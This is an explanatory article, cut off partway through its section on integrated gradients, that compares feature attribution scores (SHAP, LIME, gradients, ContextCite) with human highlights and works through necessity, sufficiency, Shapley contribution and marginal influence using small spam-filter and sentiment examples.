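# Do feature attribution scores agree with human judgements of which inputs decided a model's output?

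## Importance scores, human highlights and the difference between faithful and convincing

A feature attribution method takes a machine learning model and one input, and gives each feature of the input an *importance score*, a number for how much that feature mattered to the model's output. A *feature* is any part of the input that can receive a score, such as a word in a text, a region of an image, a column in a table of loan applications, or a step in the history of an AI agent. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) formally define the scores for a model *f* and an input *x* with *d* features as a vector of *d* real numbers that distributes credit or blame for the prediction *f(x)*. They distinguish attribution from explanation, a broader category that also includes examples and counterfactuals, and from interpretability, which is a property of a model as a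 whole.

People can produce something that looks similar to importance scores by reading the same input and marking the parts that they think decide the answer. These marks are called *human highlights*. Researchers often use them as an answer key for importance scores, but this tests the scores only under the large assumption that the person and the model relied on the same parts of the input.

### One sentence, scored and highlighted

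*ferret* (Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues, 2022), a paper on a software library for comparing attribution methods, works through the sentence "Great movie for a great nap!" A sentiment classifier gave it a probability of 0.922 for Positive, 0.064 for Neutral and 0.014 for Negative. (The paper's text calls the prediction Negative, but the printed output is Positive.) Most readers would take the sentence as a joke at the film's expense. The table shows scores from three of the paper's six methods beside the words a reader might mark. The last column is only an illustration, since Attanasio and colleagues collected no human highlights for this sentence.

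| Word | SHAP | LIME | Gradient | Reader's highlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great | 0.35 | −0.07 | 0.12 | |
| movie | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.17 | |
| for | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.06 | |
| a | 0.06 | −0.01 | 0.04 | |
| great | 0.35 | −0.24 | 0.14 | marked |
| nap | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.23 | marked |
| ! | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | |

SHAP and LIME estimate each word's importance from the model's outputs on copies of the text with some words hidden. Gradient uses the derivative of the output with respect to the input. A positive SHAP or LIME score means the word pushed the output towards Positive, and a negative score means it pushed the output away from Positive.

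SHAP assigns most of the importance to the two occurrences of "great" and none to "nap". Attanasio and colleagues concluded that "great" pushes this classifier towards Positive regardless of context. LIME gives nearly the opposite result, with "nap" as the strongest support for Positive and the second "great" as the strongest evidence against it. Differences of this size are common. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

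The reader marked "great nap" because the joke is there. The reader is also explaining why the sentence is negative, while the scores apply to the model's output, which was Positive.

### Where highlights came from

Highlights began as a training aid. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) wanted classifiers to learn from fewer labelled examples. They argued that someone who labels a film review as positive has already found reasons in the text and can mark them with modest extra effort. One of them went through 1,800 reviews with known verdicts and marked an average of 8.55 passages in each. For each marked passage, they made a copy of the review without it, then trained the classifier to be less confident about the copy than about the original. With the most training data, this raised accuracy from 88.5% to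 92.2%. A highlight in this design suggests what a classifier ought to use and gives no information about what a trained model did use.

Zaidan and colleagues called the marks "rationales", and many papers still do. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, prefer "highlight", partly because "rationale" suggests that the words were selected with human-like intent, even when a machine selected them.

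*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) shows most clearly how human highlights went from a training aid to a standard for grading explanations. Research groups had been testing explanations on different data with different metrics, which made their results hard to compare. *ERASER* put seven datasets into one format, including the film reviews, reports of clinical trials, yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, and claims to check against source texts. All seven came with human highlights, and the benchmark graded a model's explanations partly by their overlap with these. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) counted 65 datasets of human explanations for language tasks, about two dozen of them made up of highlights.

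People already supply the correct labels for most language tasks, so it seems natural to treat their reasons as authoritative too, as Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) note in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*. Grading scores against human highlights also saves work, because one annotated test set can be used for any number of methods. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) gave a more modest justification in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*. They granted that scores that agree with people need not explain the model's predictions, but assumed that users would find such scores easier to understand.

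### Grading scores against a highlight

A highlight is a set of words and an attribution method returns a list of numbers, so a comparison needs some way to turn one into the other. The most common rule, according to Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, is to keep the *k* features with the highest scores. *Precision at k* is then the share of those *k* features that appear in the highlight. If *T* is the set of top-scored features and *H* the highlight,

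$$\text{precision at } k = \frac{|T \cap H|}{k}.$$

The reader above marked two words, so *k* = 2. The two highest SHAP scores belong to the two occurrences of "great". The reader marked one of them, so SHAP scores 1/2. The top two are "nap" and "movie" for Gradient, and "nap" and the exclamation mark for LIME. Both methods also score 1/2, although the three lists are quite different. At *k* = 3, Gradient scores 2/3 and the other two score 1/3 each.

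The measure comes from the evaluation of search engines, where its faults are well known. Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results*, a textbook section, describes it as the least stable of the commonly used measures. It also depends heavily on how many correct items exist. If only eight documents are relevant, even a perfect search engine has a precision at 20 of just 0.4. Highlights have the same problem because their length varies so much. In the data that Carton and colleagues analysed, highlights covered 11.3% of the words in long film reviews but 34.6% in a set of short review snippets. Random scores would therefore have a precision of roughly 0.11 on the first set and 0.35 on the second. In the seven-token example, chance is 2/7, or 0.29, so a grade of 1/2 is only modestly better than chance.

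*Average precision* avoids the choice of *k*. One goes down the ranked list, notes the precision at each marked word, and takes the mean:

$$\text{average precision} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{w \in H} \text{precision at rank}(w).$$

Gradient ranks "nap" first (1/1) and the second "great" third (2/3), for an average of 0.83. LIME ranks "nap" first and the second "great" last of seven (2/7), for 0.64. SHAP ranks "nap" last and the two occurrences of "great" tied for first, so the average is 0.64 or 0.39, depending on how the tie is broken. Atanasova and colleagues average this figure over the test set to get one score per method. Other papers report the overlap of the two sets divided by their union, or the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of the highlight that the method recovered. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a study of hate speech detection, still uses both.

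When the model is wrong, as it is here, researchers must also choose which label to compute importance scores for. Atanasova and colleagues use the correct label, whatever the model's output was. This makes the scores comparable with the human highlight, since both concern the correct answer. But when the model misclassifies a text, the scores don't explain the output it gave.

### Faithful and plausible

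In the example, Gradient scores higher than SHAP on average precision. Attanasio and colleagues also measured how the output changes when words are deleted or only a few are kept, and judged from this that SHAP fitted the model best of the six methods. The two results are compatible because they concern different properties. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from *faithfulness*, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Overlap with a human highlight measures plausibility.

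An explanation can be faithful or convincing without being both. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a separate text generator, trained on human-written explanations, that produces an explanation for each of the model's decisions. Its output may read very well, but nothing ties it to how the model reached the decision. Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, illustrate the reverse with two hypothetical explanations of a positive film review. One stresses words a reader would expect, such as "great movie", and the other stresses words that look irrelevant. Both may be faithful, because a model can rely on words that no person would choose.

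The danger is mistaking a convincing explanation for a faithful one. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation "may be the worst-case scenario" here. An explanation that lists sensible grounds encourages the judge to trust the prediction even if the model relied on something else entirely, whereas an absurd one would at least give the judge a reason to doubt it.

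Checking whether people work better with the explanations doesn't show whether the explanations are faithful either. In another of Jacovi and Goldberg's invented cases, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon do better with this system than without it because nicer-looking highlights go with correct answers, even though none of the highlights reflects how the model reached its answer.

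From this they conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in testing its faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also exclude correct labels, since an explanation has to work for the model's mistakes as well as its successes. By that standard, Atanasova and colleagues' scores for the correct label lean towards plausibility. This is a strong argument against using the judgements of reviewers who see only the input and the explanation. It is much weaker against using those of someone who knows from an experiment what the model responds to, because that knowledge does not come from finding the explanation convincing.

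DeYoung and colleagues made the same distinction in their benchmark, stating that agreement with human highlights does not establish that the model relied on those words. Later experiments support this. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, trained image classifiers on pictures of clothing set against unrelated photographs, and added shortcuts such as a coloured square in the corner that usually matched the label. Training methods that pushed the importance scores onto the clothing raised a measure of plausibility by up to 14 percentage points on average, but when the shortcut no longer predicted the label, they improved accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training on images that showed only the clothing improved accuracy by up to 4.8 points. Plausibility and accuracy are not measured on a common scale, but the results show that explanations can come to look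 much more sensible while the model's behaviour changes little. *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (2026) found no consistent relationship between plausibility and a measure of faithfulness based on the model's internal circuits. Some of the models with the most plausible explanations scored comparatively badly on faithfulness.

Faithfulness is harder to specify than its definition suggests. In their paper on highlights, Jacovi and Goldberg call the requirement "vague and incomplete", and Shanklin and colleagues agree that it leaves important choices open. Shanklin and colleagues refer to the model's *behaviour* on a particular input, whereas Jacovi and Goldberg refer to its *reasoning*. Behaviour is easier to test because anyone who can run the model can change the input and record what happens.

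### Three questions about agreement

Talk of "agreement" between scores and people can run together three separate questions.

- Does the score match the model? This is faithfulness, and nobody can settle it without evidence about the model.
- Does the highlight match the model? This needs the same kind of evidence. One can delete the words that a person marked and see whether the output changes. Carton and colleagues ran tests of this sort on six datasets and found that human highlights do not necessarily do well.
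- Does the score match the highlight? Precision at *k* and average precision answer this, and once the scores exist the calculation makes no further use of the model.

Agreement between an importance score and a human highlight is evidence that the score matches the model only if the highlight matches the model too. Otherwise, a method can get a high grade for marking the words a sensible reader would use, whether or not the model used them. A low grade is also ambiguous, because the score, the highlight or both may be wrong.

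In the example, "great nap" explains well why the sentence is negative, but it is doubtful as an explanation of why the classifier's output was Positive at 0.922. If Attanasio and colleagues are right that "great" drove that output, SHAP scores lower on agreement with the reader's highlight because it leaves out "nap", a word the model ignored.

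## What it means for an input to be decisive

The claim that the word "great" decided the classifier's output can mean at least four things. It could mean that the output would have been different without the word, or that the word was enough to produce the output by itself. It could also mean that the word raises the output on average across the sets of words that might accompany it, or that the output is sensitive to small changes in the word. All four are reasonable uses of "decisive", and a feature can be decisive in one sense but not another.

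### Two cues under two rules

Suppose a spam filter looks for two cues, *a* (the word "winner") and *b* (the word "prize"). It outputs 1 for spam and 0 otherwise, and an email with neither word gets 0. Under an OR rule, either cue is enough for an output of 1, while an AND rule requires both. An email with both words therefore gets 1 under either rule. Was *a* decisive for that output?

Let *v(S)* be the output when only the cues in the set *S* are present. Then *a* is *necessary* if removing it changes the output, so that *v*({*b*}) = 0. It is *sufficient* if it gives the output alone, so that *v*({*a*}) = 1. (In a model with more features, a sufficient feature has to secure the output whatever values the others take.) Its *contribution* is the average rise in the output when it joins the cues already there:

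$$\text{contribution of } a = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{a\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{a,b\}) - v(\{b\})\big].$$

With more features, the average covers every order in which one could add them. This average is the Shapley value, which SHAP estimates.

*Influence at the margin* applies only to cues that come in degrees. Let *a* and *b* range from 0 (fully absent) to 1 (fully present), and let the output be *a* + *b* − *ab* for OR and *ab* for AND. These formulas match the two rules when each cue is either 0 or 1. The influence of *a* is the derivative of the output with respect to *a* when both cues equal 1.

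| Meaning of "decisive" | Test for *a* | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Does the output change without *a*? | no | yes |
| Sufficient | Does *a* alone give the output? | yes | no |
| Contributing | Average rise when *a* joins | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Influential at the margin | Slope at *a* = *b* = 1 | 0 | 1 |

The results for *b* are the same by symmetry. Necessity and sufficiency give opposite answers under each rule. The contribution is 1/2 under both rules, so it cannot distinguish them. The slope in the last row depends on the formula as well as the rule. A filter that outputs 1 whenever *a* + *b* is at least 1.5 also follows the AND rule, but its slope here is zero because a slight fall in *a* leaves the output at 1.

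Real models mix the two rules. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Tan and colleagues, 2020) uses a model that outputs 1 when 0.4*x*₁ + 0.1*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃ is at least 0.5. With all three features present, the sum is 0.6. Removing *x*₁ changes the output. Removing *x*₂ or *x*₃ alone doesn't, but removing both does. No feature is sufficient by itself, because the model requires *x*₁ AND (*x*₂ OR *x*₃). The contributions are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

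### Overdetermination

Necessity is the most familiar of the four meanings. Lawyers call it the but-for test, under which an event caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) describes it as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort cases. Under the OR rule, neither *a* nor *b* passes this test, because the output would still be 1 if either one alone were removed. Yet removing both would make the output 0, so it is hard to accept that neither contributed to it.

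Philosophers call an outcome *overdetermined* when it has two or more causes that would each have been enough to produce it. Their stock example is a forest fire started by lightning and an arsonist at the same moment. Researchers who study models usually call this *redundancy*. It is common in text because writers repeat themselves. A classifier that responds to "great" may give nearly the same output when one of two occurrences is removed.

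Redundancy can also be partial. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) gives an example in which two cues support the same prediction. Removing one substantially lowers the evidence inside the model, from 4.5 to 2.8 on the log-odds scale, but the probability only falls from 0.989 to 0.943. Someone who looked only at the probability would conclude that the cue hardly mattered.

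Theorists of causation have proposed several repairs, which give conflicting results. One tests for dependence under a hypothetical contingency. If the arsonist had stayed at home, the fire would have depended on the lightning, so the lightning is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the arsonist. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) is stricter, allowing other factors to be held fixed only at their actual values. Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026) apply this definition to the fire in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*. Under OR, the only cause is the lightning and the arsonist together, and each gets a "responsibility" of 1/2. Under AND, each is a cause on its own, with responsibility 1. *What caused what?* (2017) instead treats the pair as the cause under AND, while under OR the cause is one or the other, but it is indeterminate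 which. It objects that the stricter definition arguably reverses the logic of the two cases.

These theorists agree about what would happen if one removed either factor or both. Their dispute is over which of those facts should be called a "cause", and more experiments on the spam filter would not settle it.

In another kind of case, knowing what would happen if inputs were removed really isn't enough to identify the decisive one. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. If we consider only who throws, this is the OR rule again, and the bottle breaks with or without Suzy's throw. Most people would still say that Suzy broke it. Woydt and colleagues get this answer by holding fixed that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. Given that, the bottle would have survived without Suzy's throw.

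A spam filter could work in the same way, by checking for *a* first and looking for *b* only if *a* is missing. Its outputs would match those of an ordinary OR filter on every email, although *a* alone produced the output on this one. Discovering this takes evidence about the steps inside the model, because deleting words only shows how the output changes. An explanation could therefore be faithful to the model's behaviour while missing part of its reasoning.

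### What people mean by "this decided it"

People rarely list every necessary condition. They say a dropped match caused a fire and leave out the oxygen, though both were necessary. Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) argue in *Cause and Norm* that people pick out the factor that departs from what is normal, where "normal" covers both what usually happens and what is supposed to happen.

One experiment concerns a receptionist's pens, which administrative assistants may take but professors may not. One morning an assistant and a Professor Smith each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. This is an AND case, because the problem would not have arisen if either had not taken a pen. People's agreement that the professor caused the problem averaged 5.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.8 for the assistant.

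In a study of 3,422 people, Hitchcock and Knobe used stories in which blame has no place to test whether people were really assigning blame. In one story, a machine short-circuits if a black wire and a red wire touch the battery at the same time. The black wire is supposed to touch the battery and the red wire is not, but one day both do. Average agreement that the red wire caused the short circuit was 4.9, compared with 2.7 for the black wire. The 327 participants who were philosophy professors or had doctorates in philosophy showed the same pattern.

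In *Normality and actual causal strength*, Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017) compared AND with OR directly. In one of their stories, Suzy and Billy enter a room and set off a motion detector. Suzy is always allowed to be there. Depending on the version, Billy is allowed or forbidden, and the detector needs two people (AND) or one (OR). Each participant read a single version of one of four stories and rated the statement that Billy caused the outcome. A second experiment used events that were improbable instead of forbidden. Excluding people who failed comprehension checks left 426 participants in the first experiment and 370 in the second. The table gives the mean ratings, again from 1 to 7.

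| Kind of norm | Rule | Factor abnormal | Factor normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is allowed | AND | 5.61 | 3.37 |
| What is allowed | OR | 3.25 | 4.18 |
| What is probable | AND | 5.58 | 4.58 |
| What is probable | OR | 3.89 | 4.67 |

The abnormal factor seemed more of a cause under AND and less of one under OR. The decrease under OR is hard to explain by blame, since breaking a rule should not make someone look less responsible.

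Icard and colleagues explain it by supposing that people consider both necessity and sufficiency, in proportions that depend on what comes to mind. If *P(a)* is how readily a person imagines *a* being present, then

$$\text{causal strength of } a = (1 - P(a)) \times \text{necessity} + P(a) \times \text{sufficiency}.$$

Under OR, *a* has necessity 0 and sufficiency 1, so its strength is *P(a)*. Under AND, its necessity is 1 and its sufficiency is *P(b)*, the chance that the other cue is present. If *P(b)* = 0.5, a rare cue with *P(a)* = 0.1 has a strength of 0.95 under AND and 0.1 under OR. A common cue with *P(a)* = 0.9 has a strength of 0.55 under AND and 0.9 under OR. The formula correctly predicts the direction of all four differences in the table, although Icard and colleagues did not test whether people reason this way.

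People's judgments of what caused an outcome may depend on more than normality. *Norms moderate causal judgments in cases of double prevention* describes a case in which Mike knocks over a bottle and Peter stops Jack from catching it. The bottle would not have spilled without both Mike and Peter, but most people would say that Mike caused the spill more than Peter did. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that human explanations also attribute intent, as in "she drank the water because she was thirsty". A person who marks a word in a text may therefore mean that it is a good reason for the answer, which is not one of the four meanings in the spam example.

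None of these experiments had people mark a model's inputs, so applying the results to human highlights involves a guess. If the pattern carries over, it creates a problem for comparing highlights with importance scores. The two wires play identical parts in the short circuit, and all four tests treat them alike when "absent" means that neither wire touches the battery, so no score built on those tests could reproduce the gap between 4.9 and 2.7. A score could reproduce it with a different reference input, the "empty" case against which a method compares the real one. If the reference is the machine as designed, with the black wire touching and the red wire not, only the red wire differs from the reference, and it gets all the credit. Under an OR rule, the same reference would already produce the short circuit, so the red wire would get none. Choosing a reference input is therefore partly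 a decision about what counts as normal, and a reader may well decide differently.

It isn't obvious that attribution scores should imitate people here. Hitchcock and Knobe defend the human habit of singling out one cause because it directs attention to whatever is most worth changing, since moving a misplaced wire makes more sense than rearranging the rest of the machine around it. They also quote John Stuart Mill, David Lewis and Ned Hall on the other side. For Mill, the real cause is the whole set of conditions, and singling one out has no philosophical basis. Mill's view seems better for describing what a model's output depended on, and Hitchcock and Knobe's for deciding what to fix.

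### Is one of the four meanings the right one?

The best argument for necessity is practical. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what would have to be different to get the loan, and a necessary feature is an answer. But under the OR rule, no single cue passes the necessity test. We could apply the test to sets of features instead, and then the pair {*a*, *b*} passes. That seems logically right to me, but it no longer ranks single features, which is what an importance score is for.

 

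Sufficiency handles the OR rule well, since each cue is sufficient by itself. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, take it to be the main quantity of interest in most applications. Under AND, however, neither cue is sufficient alone. Sufficient sets can also include irrelevant factors. *Causes and Explanations* notes that dropping a lit match *and sneezing* is sufficient for a forest fire. Watson and colleagues address this by reporting only minimal sufficient sets, which stop being sufficient if any member is removed. This excludes the sneeze and gives {*a*, *b*} under AND. Under OR it gives two sets, {*a*} and {*b*}, and there is no fact about which of them decided the output.

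Contribution is attractive because it always gives each feature a number, and the numbers add up to the difference between the output and its baseline. The Shapley value is the only way to divide the credit that satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions, including equal credit for features with equal roles. But when two cues are present, it gives each 1/2 whether the model requires both (AND) or either one (OR), even though deleting one cue changes the output completely under AND and not at all under OR. Defenders can fairly reply that the Shapley value was only meant to divide credit, and that separate scores can be added for interactions between features, but users who see a high score tend to infer more than a share of the credit.

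Mothilal and colleagues checked such inferences on income and loan data and found that high-ranked features were often neither necessary nor sufficient for the model's output. To test necessity, they let a search change only one of the three features that LIME or SHAP ranked highest, and recorded how often it found an input with a different output across 200 test cases per dataset. On German credit data with 20 features, the success rate for a top feature never exceeded 50% and was often below 30%. Changing the features outside the top three succeeded almost every time, but this comparison is uneven because the search could then use 17 features at once. The sufficiency test gives better evidence. On the German credit and income data, holding a top feature fixed did almost nothing to stop the search from changing the output.

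Two features can differ in their influence at the margin even when they are equally decisive under the other meanings. In another of Mothilal and colleagues' examples, a model outputs 1 when 0.45*x*₁ + 0.1*x*₂ reaches 0.5, and both features equal 1. Setting either to zero changes the output and neither is sufficient alone, so this is an AND rule. But lowering *x*₁ by 0.12 is enough to change the output, while *x*₂ has to fall by 0.51. The output is flat around this input, so its slope is zero for both features. The difference can be measured here by the slopes of the underlying sum, 0.45 and 0.1, or by how far each feature must move to change the output. Both measures depend on the units of the features, and a slope is a poor guide to what would happen if a feature disappeared entirely.

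Each meaning therefore has a use, and each reply to a counterexample changes the question a little. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* does not try to prove that its definition is right, because it sees no convincing way to do so and holds that a definition can at most be shown to be useful. A comparison of attribution scores with human judgements therefore needs to settle on a meaning before counting disagreements. Suppose that a reader of the spam email marks only "winner", because that word is enough under the OR rule, while a method that deletes one word at a time gives "winner" a score of zero. Both are right about the filter, because the reader marked a word that was sufficient for the output and the method tested whether the word was necessary.

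## How removal and gradients assign importance

*Leave-one-out* is the method that gave "winner" a score of zero in the spam email. It runs the model on the whole input, deletes one feature, runs the model again and records the fall in the output. If *N* is the set of all *M* features and *v(S)* is again the output when only the features in *S* are present, the score of feature *i* is

$$v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}).$$

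Leave-one-out takes *M* + 1 model calls, one for the whole input and one for each deletion. It scores cues by the necessity test, so each cue gets 1 under the AND rule but 0 under the OR rule, where the cues are redundant.

One remedy is to delete several features at once, but the number of combinations doubles with each added feature. A note of 44 words has about 18 trillion subsets. LIME, ContextCite and KernelSHAP therefore run the model on a sample of subsets and fit a linear formula to the outputs. They sample different subsets and weight them differently, which is enough to change the scores.

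### Fitting a line to many deletions

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which works as follows.

1. Describe each copy of the input by a list *z* of ones and zeros, where 1 means that a feature is present and 0 that it is missing.
2. Make many copies with randomly chosen features missing, and run the model on each.
3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original, using exp(−*D*²/*σ*²), where *D* is the distance from the original and *σ* sets how quickly the weight falls.
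4. Fit a linear formula *g(z)* = *w*₀ + *w*₁*z*₁ + … + *w*ₘ*z*ₘ that minimises the weighted squared error, with at most *K* non-zero coefficients. Those coefficients are the importance scores.

The user chooses the number of model calls. With 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction by a large image network took about ten minutes.

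The spam email has four possible copies. Suppose LIME samples each equally often and every deleted word halves a copy's weight. The full email then has weight 1, each one-word copy 1/2 and the empty copy 1/4, and the best-fitting line gives each cue a score of 1/3 under OR and 2/3 under AND. More generally, if each deletion multiplies the weight by *p*, the score is *p*/(1 + *p*) under OR and 1/(1 + *p*) under AND. When *p* is close to 0, only the nearest copies count and LIME reproduces leave-one-out. When *p* is 1, all copies count equally and the score is 1/2 under both rules. The credit a redundant cue receives therefore depends on *p*, which is set independently of the spam filter.

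*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to language models. It treats each sentence of the *context*, the material that a model received along with a question, as a feature. The output is the probability of the response that the model has already given. The method deletes random sets of sentences, with every subset equally likely, and computes the probability of that same response each time. It then converts the probabilities to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and fits a linear formula to them with a penalty called the *lasso*, which sets most coefficients to exactly zero.

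The penalty reduces the number of deletions the method needs. In one example, about the weather in Antarctica, the context had 98 sentences and ContextCite needed only 32 random deletions, whereas leave-one-out would have needed 98. Ordinary regression cannot determine 98 coefficients from 32 outputs, but the lasso can often find a good answer if only a few of the coefficients matter. Here, two sentences accounted for most of the response. The effect of removing both was about the sum of their separate effects, so a linear formula fitted well. It would have fitted badly if the two sentences had repeated the same fact.

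Cohen-Wang and colleagues say they want to identify the sentences that *caused* a statement, which may differ from the sentences that *support* it. If a model misinterprets a sentence and generates a false statement as a result, the sentence should get a high score even though it doesn't support that statement. A person asked to mark the evidence for the statement might reasonably mark nothing.

ContextCite uses log-odds, which are infinite for an output of exactly 0 or 1, so to apply it to the spam filter we can use outputs of 0.01 and 0.99 instead, or −4.6 and 4.6 in log-odds. If all deletions are weighted equally, a cue's score is the average log-odds with the cue minus the average without it. Before the penalty shrinks it, each cue's score is 4.6 under both rules, from 4.6 − 0 under OR and 0 − (−4.6) under AND.

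### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

The Shapley value, which measured each cue's contribution in the spam example, averages over every order in which one could add the features. Grouping the orders by the set *S* of features that come before *i* gives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in *S* come before *i* in a random order. With two cues, the fraction is 1/2 for each of the two possible sets, which gives the contributions of 1/2 worked out earlier for both rules.

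An exact calculation takes 2^*M* model calls, so it is feasible only for small inputs. The simplest shortcut is to average over a random sample of orders. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, found another route. They proved that a linear fit to all the subsets returns the Shapley values exactly if each subset *z* with |*z*| features present has the weight

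$$\pi(z) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z|}\,|z|\,(M-|z|)}.$$

KernelSHAP is this regression run on a sample of subsets. An earlier paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), reported that regression gave much more accurate estimates than sampling feature orders for two non-linear decision trees, one using 10 features and the other using 3 out of 100. Delaunay used up to 512 subsets per input, which gives exact values only for texts of nine words or fewer.

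The weights explain much of the difference between KernelSHAP and LIME. With ten features, a subset that contains one feature and a subset that contains nine both have weight 0.1, while a subset of five has weight 0.0014. KernelSHAP therefore gives nearly empty inputs as much weight as nearly complete ones, whereas LIME gives more weight to copies close to the original. KernelSHAP's formula also gives infinite weight to the full input and the empty one, which forces the line to pass through both, so the scores add up exactly to *v(N)* − *v(∅)*. LIME has no such constraint, and in the OR example above its line predicts 1.11 for the full email, where the filter's output is 1.

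*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) treats KernelSHAP as one case of a general method in which one chooses a simple kind of formula, a way of perturbing the input and a measure of error. That seems the right way to see the whole group. Equally weighted deletions and Shapley weights give the same share of the credit when there are two cues, but they can differ when there are more. If any one of five sentences is enough to produce a response, the Shapley value gives each sentence 1/5 of the total effect. A fit to equally weighted deletions gives each only 1/16, since a sentence makes a difference only when the other four are all missing. Leave-one-out gives each of them zero.

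### Ways to remove a feature

All these formulas rely on *v(S)*, but most models cannot run with part of their input missing. *Deletion* shortens a text, as when ContextCite removes sentences. It leaves only real words, but everything after the gap shifts to an earlier position. *Masking* keeps the positions by putting a placeholder where the feature was, such as a special mask token or a grey patch in an image. Either placeholder can produce inputs unlike anything in the model's training data. A column in a table of loan applications must contain some value, so the usual choice is *replacement*, which fills the column with values from other applicants and averages the output over many of them.

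The scores depend on which applicants supply the replacement values. Suppose a model outputs 1 for high incomes and 0 for low ones. The table lists each income in both dollars and euros, but the model reads only the dollar column. Half of all applicants have high incomes, so the average output is 1/2. For an applicant with a high income, the output is 1/2 above average, and the scores divide that difference between the columns. If the replacement values come from all applicants, the dollar column gets 1/2 and the euro column gets 0. If they come only from applicants who match on the columns kept, keeping the euro column also fixes the dollar value, so each column gets 1/4 even though the model never reads the euro column.

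Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by borrowing values from matching applicants, but to make the calculation practical they usually assume that features are independent, which means borrowing from everyone. The definition and the usual estimate therefore measure different things when features are correlated. Sarpong and Commey describe a continuing dispute over which to use. One side objects that borrowing from everyone creates impossible applicants, and the other that matching confuses correlation with influence. The second objection is more serious when asking what the model's output depended on, because matching can give credit to a column that the model ignores and that therefore cannot have decided anything.

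Scores also depend on how much of the text counts as one feature. Ribeiro and colleagues' text version of LIME treats a word as one feature however often it appears, so removing "great" removes every occurrence. The software that scored "Great movie for a great nap!" treated the two occurrences separately. If either "great" alone were enough for a positive prediction, leave-one-out would give each occurrence a score of zero but the word as a whole full credit.

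### Gradients

Gradient-based scores avoid removal. A neural network computes its output in a forward pass, and one backward pass then gives the derivative of the output with respect to every number in the input. The *plain gradient* uses this derivative as the score:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

For the spam filter, the derivative with respect to *a* is 1 − *b* under OR and *b* under AND. With both cues present, these equal 0 and 1, the slopes found earlier, and match the leave-one-out scores. They match here because both formulas are straight lines in *a* when *b* is fixed. For the AND filter with a threshold of 1.5, the slope is 0 but the leave-one-out score is still 1.

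Words need an extra step because a language model represents each word as a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers called an *embedding*, so the gradient for one word is also a vector. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) describes several ways researchers have reduced this gradient to a single score. They have added up the absolute values (the L1 norm), taken the vector's length (the L2 norm), or taken the mean of its values.

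The mean of a word's gradient can rank words in the opposite order to its L1 or L2 norm. Suppose one word has the gradient (3, −3, 0) and another has (1, 1, 1). The first has the larger L1 norm, 6 against 3, and the larger L2 norm, 4.2 against 1.7, but the smaller mean, 0 against 1. A norm also can't be negative, so it doesn't show whether a word pushed the output up or down.

*Gradient times input* multiplies each derivative by the corresponding input value and adds up the results for each word. If the two words above have the embeddings (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 1), their scores are −3 and 2, so the word that ranked first on either norm now counts against the output. The product estimates how much the output would fall if the feature went to zero, assuming the slope stays constant between the two values. In the spam filter, both inputs equal 1, so the multiplication leaves the scores at 0 and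 1.

### Integrated gradients and the reference input

The slope usually does not stay the same. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of an output that rises in step with *x* until *x* = 1 and then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 the gradient is 0, although the output would fall from 1 to 0 if *x* did. Their method, *integrated gradients*, averages the slope along a straight line from a reference input *x′* to the real input *x*:

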